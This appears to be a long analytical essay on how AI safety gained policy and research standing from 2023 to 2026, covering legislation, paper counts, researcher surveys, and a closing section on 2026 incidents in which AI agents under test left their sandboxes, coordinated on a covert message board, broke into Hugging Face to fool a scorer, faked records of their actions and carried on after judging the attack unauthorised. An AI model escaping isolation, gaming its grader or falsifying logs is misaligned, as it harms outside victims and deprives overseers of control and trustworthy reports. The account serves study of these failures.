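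Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* reports that the number of AI lobbyists on Capitol Hill rose by nearly 170 percent in three years. This increase doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the growth in the companies' power, since they were already huge, or that they all wanted the same thing. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's main AI safety bill of 2024, while Anthropic cautiously supported the amended version and Musk endorsed it.

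*The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) describes Big Tech companies as a new type of policy entrepreneur, active at every stage of policymaking. Taeihagh thinks public backlash can still defeat them, according to NUS's *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*. He had expected more clashes between companies and governments but found that generative AI had brought them closer together.

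### What did not last

California's bill, SB 1047, was the most ambitious attempt at binding rules in the United States. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

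Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order could be issued and revoked quickly because neither step needed a vote in Congress.

Three weeks later, France hosted the third summit in the series begun at Bletchley. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefits. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About sixty countries signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the statement paid too little attention to national security, so its refusal was not simply a rejection of the concerns raised at Bletchley.

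That same week Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both dropped the word "safety", which had become a political liability, but continued part of their earlier work by testing advanced models. Washington's AI plan of July 2025 gave the American centre the job of evaluating these models for national security risks.

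Newsom signed a weaker California law, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

### Whether advocates moved too early

Leicht wrote *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) after the veto but before Trump returned to office. He accepts that the risks are real but complains that the policy window opened before most of the dangerous capabilities existed, so advocates had to ask for rules about technology nobody had yet built.

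Advocates of such rules needed frightening scenarios to justify them. Their written warnings were usually careful, but short meetings and news reports dropped the caveats. Some officials came away believing that AI would soon help people make biological weapons, and the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models gave little extra help. The rules also required paperwork immediately, while their benefit was to prevent disasters that might not happen for years.

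Leicht adds that the campaigns left safety advocates with allies and enemies they had not chosen. In Europe, advocates helped save the whole AI Act, including parts that business and the right disliked. In California, the Hollywood actors' union supported SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as an attempt to protect jobs. Opponents also learned to work together and would organise faster against the next bill.

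He considers the safety institutes the best result of these years. They attracted far less opposition than regulation, built up expertise in government, and could advise with authority when the next policy window opened. He thinks advocates should have concentrated on securing funding and a firm legal basis for them.

Events in 2025 mostly support him. The institutes outlasted the executive order, and the American one had been vulnerable partly because Congress had never put it into law. SB 53 is a point against him, since it passed despite organised opposition. Its sponsors, though, had dropped the parts of SB 1047 that companies disliked most. It is also doubtful that governments would have created the institutes without the alarm he regrets. The British one came out of a summit about catastrophic risk, and the American one began alongside Biden's order.

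Leicht concedes that nobody in 2023 could count on another window. If advocates believed it was their only chance, he says, they should have pushed harder for binding rules. He also admits that his case is weaker if dangerous capabilities arrive in a sudden jump, with no smaller accidents beforehand as warnings.

The earlier cases give some reason to expect more policy windows. DeLeo and colleagues found that windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, and the asteroid researchers had a second chance two years after NASA shelved their plan, though that chance depended on a comet. Campaigning for binding rules in 2023 was therefore a gamble on how long AI safety would have to wait for another window, whereas an institute would have been useful however long the wait.

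It is less certain that the institutes can use the next window. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that, beyond advising and monitoring, they need formal powers to respond to a crisis, and that governments should decide in advance what would trigger those powers.

### The five test questions

1. What existed before? There was a small research field with wealthy backers, experienced organisers of open letters and a proposal for government monitoring. The European Union was already drafting a law. No government had a body dedicated to testing advanced models for catastrophic risks.

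2. What did the event reveal? Specialists learned little about the method, which OpenAI had already published. They were more surprised by how many people wanted to use it, and by GPT-4. For the public and most politicians, the ability itself was new.

3. What changed within two years? By November 2024 there were safety institutes in several countries, two international summits, an American executive order and a European law with rules for general-purpose models. The main channels were institutions, money and new venues for discussion. The order lasted less than fifteen months.

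4. What would have happened without it? Another company would probably have released something similar within a year or so, since Google had comparable systems and Anthropic had already trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude. The European law would have passed anyway, probably with weaker rules for general-purpose models. The Bletchley summit is harder to imagine without ChatGPT, the letters and a prime minister looking for a role.

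5. Did the field move, or only policy? Policy clearly moved, and then moved part of the way back. Some leading researchers changed their public position, which made it easier for others to discuss extinction. But safety papers had been increasing since 2016, so the political response alone can't show how much of the field's later growth was due to ChatGPT.

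## What paper counts and surveys of researchers show, 2016 to 2026

Governments changed their views on AI safety quickly, then partly reversed them. A research field changes more slowly, through many separate decisions about what to study, what to publish and whom to hire. Two counts of conference papers and four surveys of AI researchers record some of these decisions. They help show whether AI safety owes its standing to ChatGPT, to work its researchers had already published, or to the arrival of language models that anyone could study.

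### Two counts of conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The three most prestigious, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accept 20 to 30 percent of submissions. Their reviewers mostly work on topics other than safety, so the number of safety papers accepted is a fair measure of safety research's legitimacy in the field.

A count published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that these three conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, ethics and fairness, reliability and explanation, or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, under AI safety.

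Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three, a more general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. Silva wanted to find out whether research on harm to Black people had grown along with safety research, and found that it had not. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named a Black community. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the study's rules assign most work on social bias to ethics rather than safety.

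Silva first used a language model to screen every title and abstract for safety or ethics, keeping doubtful cases. Silva then used a longer set of instructions to assess how central the concern was to each remaining paper, and dropped those in which it was only a side note. The second step removed almost a third of the safety candidates.

| Year | Papers accepted at three conferences | Safety papers | Share | Share at ten conferences |
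|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | – |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.7% (average of 2021 and 2022) |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.7% (average of 2021 and 2022) |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | – |

The two counts have too much in common for their columns of shares to confirm each other independently. Both relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sorted papers into almost the same four classes. The three conferences they share also supply 59 percent of Silva's papers. Their agreement shows that the method gives stable results but leaves open whether the definition is the right one.

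Silva also repeated both steps on samples with a model from a different family. At the first step, the two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether to keep a paper. At the second, they agreed 85 percent of the time, but a good part of that agreement could be chance because most papers passed. The totals are therefore less precise than their decimal places suggest, though an error of this size could not produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

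The classification of borderline papers matters more for the claim that safety has overtaken ethics. Silva found 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers in 2025, a gap that a few borderline decisions could close. The lead is much clearer at the seven conferences that do not specialise in ethics, where safety had 1,255 papers and ethics 836. Ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of all accepted papers throughout, while safety grew from almost nothing.

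### Why Georgetown's figure is about 2 percent

In *Still a drop in the bucket*, Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory reported that about 45,000 articles on AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023, only about 2 percent of all AI research.

ETO had to write its own definition because, as it explains, the field has no authoritative journal, no category of its own in the main research archives and no agreed boundary. Staff labelled articles by hand until the definition gave consistent results, and ETO then trained a model to find similar articles. The definition is deliberately broad. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* includes algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the notable topics, and Silva would put most of that work under ethics or reliability. Semafor's coverage of ETO's research noted that some people in the safety field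 dislike using the term "AI safety" so broadly.

ETO finds a smaller share despite its broader definition, partly because it divides by a far larger total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on medical uses of AI make up roughly a tenth of English-language AI research from 2019 to 2024. That implies about two million articles in six years, many of them by people who use AI as a tool and have no particular reason to study its safety. ETO's 2 percent also covers a period that ended in 2023, before the largest jump at the conferences.

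ETO's figures also show growth before ChatGPT. The number of articles in its broad safety category grew by 315 percent between 2017 and 2022, and hardly any of them could have been a response to ChatGPT, which was released at the end of that period. But safety made up about 2 percent of AI research in both that count and the later one, so safety research, broadly defined, was mostly keeping pace with the rapid growth of AI research overall.

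### Which papers could have followed ChatGPT

The year of a conference is a poor guide to when its authors did the work. Authors submitted their papers for ICLR 2023 in late September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. The ICML 2023 deadline was in late January, eight weeks after the release, which left time to add a paragraph but rarely to carry out a new project. NeurIPS 2023, whose deadline was in mid-May, was the first of the three that could contain much work begun after ChatGPT's release. Authors submitting to ICLR 2024 had ten months between the release and the deadline in late September 2023.

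About half of the papers in the 2023 row come from ICLR and ICML, so the row mixes work from before and after the release. If those two conferences had the same proportion of safety papers as in 2022, about 2.1 percent of NeurIPS papers were on safety, roughly double the earlier level. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that the rise had begun by May 2023.

The largest jump came in 2024, the first full year of papers that could have followed ChatGPT. The share rose from 1.5 to 4.2 percent at the three conferences and from 1.5 to 4.0 percent at Silva's ten.

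Extending the earlier trend gives an estimate of how much of this would have happened anyway. From 2019 to 2022 the share grew by about 42 percent a year. At that rate it would have reached 2.8 percent in 2025, less than half of the actual 6.1 percent. But the calculation starts from only nine papers in 2019, and a few more would have made the early growth look much slower. Starting from 2020 instead gives growth of 16 percent a year and a share of 1.5 percent in 2025. By these two estimates, the earlier trend does not account for 54 to 75 percent of the safety papers in 2025.

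Safety's share of papers kept rising after political interest in AI safety fell back early in 2025, at about the time of the Paris summit. It reached 8.3 percent at the two 2026 conferences, to which authors submitted papers in September 2025 and January 2026. Downs's cycle of alarm and boredom describes the politicians of these years better than the researchers. Some of the continued growth may be a delayed effect of earlier interest, though, since a student who started a doctorate in 2023 would be publishing regularly by 2025.

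### What three explanations predict

ChatGPT and the public warnings that followed in 2023 may have made AI safety respectable. If so, the number of safety papers should grow faster after the release, and many of the new authors should be people who had previously avoided the subject. Topics that once damaged researchers' reputations, such as deceptive AI and loss of control, should grow the most. Researchers' opinions of safety work should start to improve only after November 2022.

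Or perhaps reviewers were accepting more safety papers because the field was producing good work, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If so, paper counts should start rising well before ChatGPT, and their growth need not change pace suddenly. Researchers' opinions of the field should also improve early, as results accumulate.

Researchers may also simply have gained something to study, along with jobs and grants for studying it, which would not require anyone to change their opinion of extinction risk. If so, the number of papers should grow after the release of usable language models, newcomers should write most of the papers, and the popular topics should be those that need only a model and a computer.

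The publication record alone can't easily explain the break in 2024, because nothing about the older papers changed in 2023. Those papers may still have mattered by giving newcomers methods and problems to start from. The timing cannot separate the effect of greater respectability from that of greater access, because the public warnings came in the same months that good language models became widely available. Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and they soon leaked to the public. In July it released Llama 2, which anyone could download, inspect and retrain. One version was trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests.

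### Who wrote the papers

The three-conference count also recorded which safety papers had a link to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of the nine safety papers had one in 2019, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be retrieved in 2026, or 16 percent. Over that period, the number of papers from the dedicated safety community grew thirtyfold, while the number from people with no visible tie to it grew about two hundredfold.

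These figures understate the community's part. The search covered only a fixed list of organisations, and the researchers who ran it think it missed about a tenth of the affiliations. It also can't identify researchers who took up the subject after reading a safety forum or attending a course. Even so, there would have to be several times as many missing links as known ones to change the overall finding.

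Fewer papers acknowledge philanthropic funding than the field's history might suggest. Over the whole period, 120 papers, or about one in twenty, acknowledge Open Philanthropy, by far the largest donor. No other charitable funder appears in more than ten. Company researchers appear more often. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

A volunteer estimate puts the number of people working full-time at safety organisations at about 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Staff working on policy, advocacy and similar tasks grew from 100 to 500. Technical staff roughly doubled, from 300 to 600, while safety papers at the three conferences grew more than fifteenfold. The estimate depends on guesses about each organisation. It also leaves out most academics, who belong to universities, so it is a reasonable measure of the dedicated community. That community clearly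 did not grow fast enough to write all these papers itself.

Much of the recent growth also came from countries where that community had little presence. In the ETO data, which use the broad definition, articles with an American author rose by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, those with a Chinese author by 365 percent, and those with an Indian author nearly sixteenfold.

Newcomers wrote most of the additional papers, as one would expect if the subject had become either respectable or easy to study. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that a well-funded movement hired more people, who wrote more papers. Most people who now publish on AI safety are outside the closed community that Ahmed and colleagues described.

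### What the papers are about

If fear of catastrophe had become respectable, conference papers ought to be full of it. They are not. Silva found that three topics account for 72 percent of safety papers:

- Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, has 761 papers.
- Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422.
- Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, has 398.

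Very few papers in either count address the topics closest to the field's public warnings. Papers on scheming and deception, keeping control of an uncooperative AI, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risk total 28, or 1.3 percent. The three-conference count includes 101, or 4.3 percent. A language model's decisions about such fine categories are unreliable, as the gap between the two counts illustrates.

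The older, more philosophical side of the field barely grew. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-seeking systems that Yudkowsky's institute had promoted, went from six papers in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Its share of the safety papers in Silva's count fell from 17.6 percent to 0.6 percent.

These numbers probably make catastrophic risk look more neglected than it is. Neither count includes company reports, preprints or forum posts, where much of this work appears. A researcher who worries about extinction may also write an interpretability paper without mentioning that worry, and a cautious one might omit it on purpose. In Silva's data, 37 percent of safety abstracts describe no harm. If authors are still leaving extinction out to please reviewers, the concern has not become fully respectable.

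The popular topics fit the idea that researchers had been waiting for something to study. Nearly 94 percent of Silva's safety papers measure their results automatically, and only about 1 percent study people. A student can download one model and examine its inner workings, attack it or retrain it in time for the next deadline.

ChatGPT and its rivals also gave researchers models trained to refuse requests, which had hardly existed before. The language models people could download in 2022 would continue almost any text they received, so there were few refusals to overcome. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed how to compute a string of odd characters that made open chat models answer harmful requests, and found that the same strings often worked on closed models such as ChatGPT. This work applied the existing idea of adversarial examples to a new target, and other researchers could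 join in at once.

In Silva's data, work on attacks, defences and limits on what models can do rose from 18 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. The share of papers aimed at understanding models fell from 56 percent to about 33 percent over the same period, although the number of these papers rose.

### Why ethics did not grow in the same way

Access to language models cannot be the whole explanation. AI ethics researchers got the same models on the same day, and ChatGPT was as suitable for studying stereotypes as for studying jailbreaks, yet the share of conference papers on ethics barely changed.

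Part of the difference is that ethics was already an established subject in 2020, with its own conferences and 318 papers in Silva's count, while safety had 34. Ethics started at 5 percent of all papers, which was too large a share to grow thirteenfold. Ethics researchers also rely more on evidence that can't be downloaded, such as interviews, audits and records from systems in use, although most of their papers use automatic measurements too.

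Jobs are another likely reason, because doctoral students could see from companies' research which skills the best-paying employers wanted. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what five large AI companies and six American universities published about generative AI. Of 9,439 papers between January 2020 and March 2025, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing, and left research on bias almost entirely to the universities.

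Companies need alignment training to make their products usable, whatever they think about extinction. They also influence what other researchers work on, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each receive far more citations for their safety papers than any university that Strauss and colleagues examined. A search for charitable donors would miss the money companies spend on alignment.

The public warnings of 2023 may also have helped, since the famous people behind them publicly backed safety rather than ethics. The paper counts cannot separate this effect from the appeal of company jobs. The papers' topics suggest that researchers took up the parts of safety that companies wanted and that anyone could test, and did little work on the frightening parts.

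### Old work under a new name

Some of the growth may come from researchers relabeling their work. An engineer who studied "robustness" in 2019 could call the same research "AI safety" in 2024, when the term had become attractive to funders. Language models that read only titles and abstracts would have trouble detecting this. Silva's second step should catch papers that mention safety only in passing, but not those that present an old project as a new one throughout.

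The definitions have a similar effect. Silva classifies attacks on image-recognition programs as reliability research and attacks on large language models as safety research. A laboratory that spent 2019 fooling image-recognition programs and 2024 fooling chatbots would move from one class to the other, even if its methods and motives had stayed the same. The thousands of earlier papers on adversarial examples mostly fall outside the count for this reason, which makes the safety research of 2019 and 2020 look smaller than people in the field would have thought it was.

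Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broader definition. They searched the papers of twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and had a language model check the results. This left 6,442 papers, with almost equal numbers purely about safety and purely about ethics. Silva compared the two sets and found that only 27 percent of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety met the narrower definition. Most of the rest fell under reliability or general machine learning.

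Much of the apparent growth therefore depends on how safety research is defined. If researchers had only moved from reliability to safety, the share of reliability papers should have fallen as the share of safety papers rose. Silva's yearly figures cover only safety and ethics, so they can't show whether it did. Effort has probably still shifted, because a chatbot that helps someone build a weapon raises problems that a misread photograph does not. But the reported growth in safety research from 0.3 to 8.3 percent of the leading conferences is for research on highly capable models, and hardly any such models existed in 2019.

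Relabelling could also involve large numbers of ethics researchers changing sides, but Roytburg and Miller provide some evidence against this. In their study of co-authorship, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one of the two camps, and 5 percent of the papers provided more than 85 percent of the connections between them. The camps are less separate than these figures suggest, though, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

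Another complication is that language-model research as a whole grew. By ETO's count, researchers published over 130,000 articles in English about large language models from 2019 to 2024, while the field grew by 886 percent. Safety papers at the three conferences grew about fortyfold in the same years, but they started from so few that the comparison means little. A better test would be the share of language-model papers each year that are about safety. If that share has stayed level since 2020, safety research simply grew along with the field, and neither ChatGPT's fame nor Hinton's reputation would have made much difference.

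### What researchers said they wanted

Authors choose topics for many reasons, so surveys of their views are a useful addition to paper counts. Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times with nearly identical questions. Its questions include how much more or less society should prioritise safety research than it does now, and when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

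| When researchers answered | Number of respondents | Want more or much more priority for safety | Year by which they give human-level AI a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | just under half | 2061 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 69% | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | about 70% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the numbers of respondents. DailyAI reported the 70 percent figure for 2023. Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts did not publish until September 2026.

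According to AI Impacts, people answered the 2023 survey fourteen months after the 2022 one, which puts the earlier answers in about August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused the rise from just under half to 69 percent, and the figure rose only three more points in the two years after its release.

The surveys are the best evidence that opinion in the field had shifted by the summer of 2022, before the public paid attention. They don't show what persuaded researchers. It could have been the published work, the safety teams at large companies, the surprising abilities of GPT-3, or years of news about biased software. The news about bias is a possible cause because the survey counts any work meant to reduce the risks of AI as safety research.

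ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed when researchers expect human-level AI. The expected date became twelve years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after shifting by only two years between 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of human power, stayed at 5 percent from 2022 to 2023, then doubled to 10 percent by December 2024. Researchers first came to expect powerful AI sooner and only later thought catastrophe more likely, though with three surveys this order could be due to chance.

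The flat line after 2022 calls for caution for several reasons. Respondents said whether they wanted more or less research *than at present*, and there was far more of it in 2024 than in 2022, so someone who gave the same answer both times was asking for a higher level of effort the second time. AI Impacts also took its 2022 respondents from two conferences and its later ones from six publications and conferences. The response rate was 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

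None of these problems makes it likely that ChatGPT caused the earlier rise, but they mean it could have affected opinion more than the three points suggest.

Researchers who want more safety research do not necessarily fear extinction. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent of respondents said that AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said this about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent of respondents preferred faster progress than at present and 34 percent preferred slower progress.

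Anonymous surveys record private opinions, but legitimacy depends partly on what people think they can say in front of colleagues. In 2022 more than two-thirds of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, yet only 1 percent of papers at the main conferences were about safety. Some of these people may have kept quiet because everyone else did, like the subjects in Yudkowsky's example of the smoke-filled room. The letters of 2023 could have ended that silence without changing many minds. But researchers who wanted society to do more about safety may instead have preferred that someone else do the work, at least until they had a model to study and an employer who wanted the results.

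The available figures stop too early to show any effect of the AI agent break-ins of 2026. The latest survey took place in December 2024, and the paper counts include only papers submitted by January 2026, months before the first reports of those incidents.

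## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the argument over warning shots

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Safety researchers had warned for years about systems that pursue a goal in unintended ways and get around their controls, so the break-in was much closer to what they feared than the release of a chatbot had been.

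It also fits Birkland's definition better than ChatGPT did, because it harmed an identifiable victim and no company planned it as publicity. It may not meet two of his conditions, though. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the public did, and other break-ins soon came to light, which made the event look less rare.

### What the agents did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, when the company was training research models that it did not plan to release. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, each in an isolated virtual computer, but they shared a service for installing software. Some of them used it to leave notes for each other and to reach the open internet.

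One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity brought the shared service down, and security staff repaired it without understanding what the notes meant. The tests then resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. An agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

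OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. They handed out assignments, and some risked failing their own task to collect information for the group.

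The agents seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's data sets, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce any flag within hours of setting up the board. The agents assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

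This was reward hacking, like the robot hand that blocked the camera in 2017, but on a far larger scale. Some agents also faked entries in the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found minor fabrications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

Both accounts rest on data from OpenAI. The outside team spent six days at the company, focused on a single week of activity and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading. It took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although the team says the company cut nothing important beyond what the report notes. The team also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text.

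Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training.

### A second Morris worm?

The Morris worm and the attack on Hugging Face both came out of research, not from criminals or a foreign state. Morris was a graduate student, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than its customers get. But Morris wrote the instructions the worm followed, including the copying rate that made it so disruptive, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

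Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune concluded that the AI did not know it was hacking. The transcripts OpenAI published a month later contradict Fortune's conclusion for at least some agents. Several wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then carried on, while others refused to take part. Morris had also entered computers without permission, so in both events "accident" describes the consequences better than the break-ins themselves.

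The worm did more noticeable damage than the agents did. It stopped people at universities and laboratories from working, and they could see the cause on their own machines. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but they didn't affect OpenAI's customers. Most people learned of the attack only from company statements and the news.

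Those statements did not immediately name the culprit. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's alarm went off three days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The disclosure was quick, but it depended on one company's willingness to admit fault.

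The largest difference is that the worm led to the founding of CERT within two weeks, while the nearest equivalent in 2026 is a proposal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's plan for outsiders to determine which training encouraged an AI's misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

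A commenter on the LessWrong version of the METR and Redwood report objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested a law giving investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes. CERT managed without legal powers because the network's administrators had asked for help. AI companies have secrets to keep from their rivals, so an investigator without such powers can work only by invitation.

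### Which responses had already begun

Much of what governments and companies did in the next three months looks like a response to the break-ins, but some of it had begun earlier or had other causes.

Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that by mid-August members of Congress were demanding urgent action. The White House had also announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the incident influenced it.

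On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It attributed its tighter safeguards to both the incident and the abilities of its next model, Astra, so it might have slowed down anyway. The change in monitoring is easier to attribute to the break-in. OpenAI already had software that scanned agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

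Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, said that the company had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The most likely reason is the break-ins by its own AI agents.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for AI companies to host outside evaluators and agree on the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. But Amodei was also worried that AI was beginning to improve itself, which Anthropic had written about at length in June, before the attack. The break-ins probably made people more receptive to a concern he already had.

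Late that month, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. It did so because another agent had gotten past restrictions on its internet access, in an incident separate from the one in July.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

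A day earlier, President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. The break-ins may well have prompted it. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

Research support came later, in October, when Nvidia promised British researchers $50 million worth of computing a year for five years to work on the safety of agents, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. Groups led by Oxford and University College London are among the recipients. Of all the responses, this comes closest to a new research programme on the problem the incident exposed. But the pledge is for computing time, and universities will still have to find most of the people. OpenAI also agreed to work with a Polish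 state institute on ways to test AI systems, as The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* reports.

On 24 October the British government promised another £120 million for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new laboratory to detect biological threats. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to the break-ins, but the package had other causes too. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language. The institute was founded in 2023, before the break-ins, and the biological laboratory has little to do with runaway agents.

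The conference papers counted so far were submitted before the attack, so none of this can have affected them. ICLR 2027, whose deadline normally falls in late September, is the first of the three main conferences that could include much research prompted by the attack.

### The dispute over warning shots

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", a term with a long history in debates about AI safety. The hopeful argument associated with the term has four steps, each of which can fail separately: AI will do visible harm before it does catastrophic harm, people will recognise AI as the cause, they will conclude that its development needs stricter limits, and companies and governments will impose those limits in time.

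Early writers on AI safety often doubted there would be any warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers that doubt less justified now, and the break-ins of 2026 weaken it further. But one clear warning doesn't guarantee another. The agents involved kept their plans on a message board that investigators could read, and systems that are better at faking their records might leave less evidence.

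In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, worries that people might not recognise a warning shot. She imagines an AI that kills several thousand intensive care patients because it has decided that this minimises costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames faulty software, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest or made up their minds.

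She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT met these conditions for her. She had studied the debate over whether machines could learn human language, and when one did, she left her job to campaign.

The Hugging Face attack was less confusing than Elmore's example. Reporters got the motive partly wrong at first, but within a week it was public knowledge that AI agents had done it and whose they were. The evidence was in one company's records, and the company admitted it. Deaths spread over many hospitals would be much harder to trace. The events of 2026 meet her last condition least well, because people who agree about what happened still disagree about what to do next.

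The essayist Gwern had explained why after an earlier scare over Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He wrote, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

OpenAI's findings support both readings. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in the best case, which makes the problem look like a badly configured test. But hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that some of them had identified as unauthorised, and a badly configured test does not explain why training had produced such agents. OpenAI drew both conclusions and promised stronger isolation and more work on alignment.

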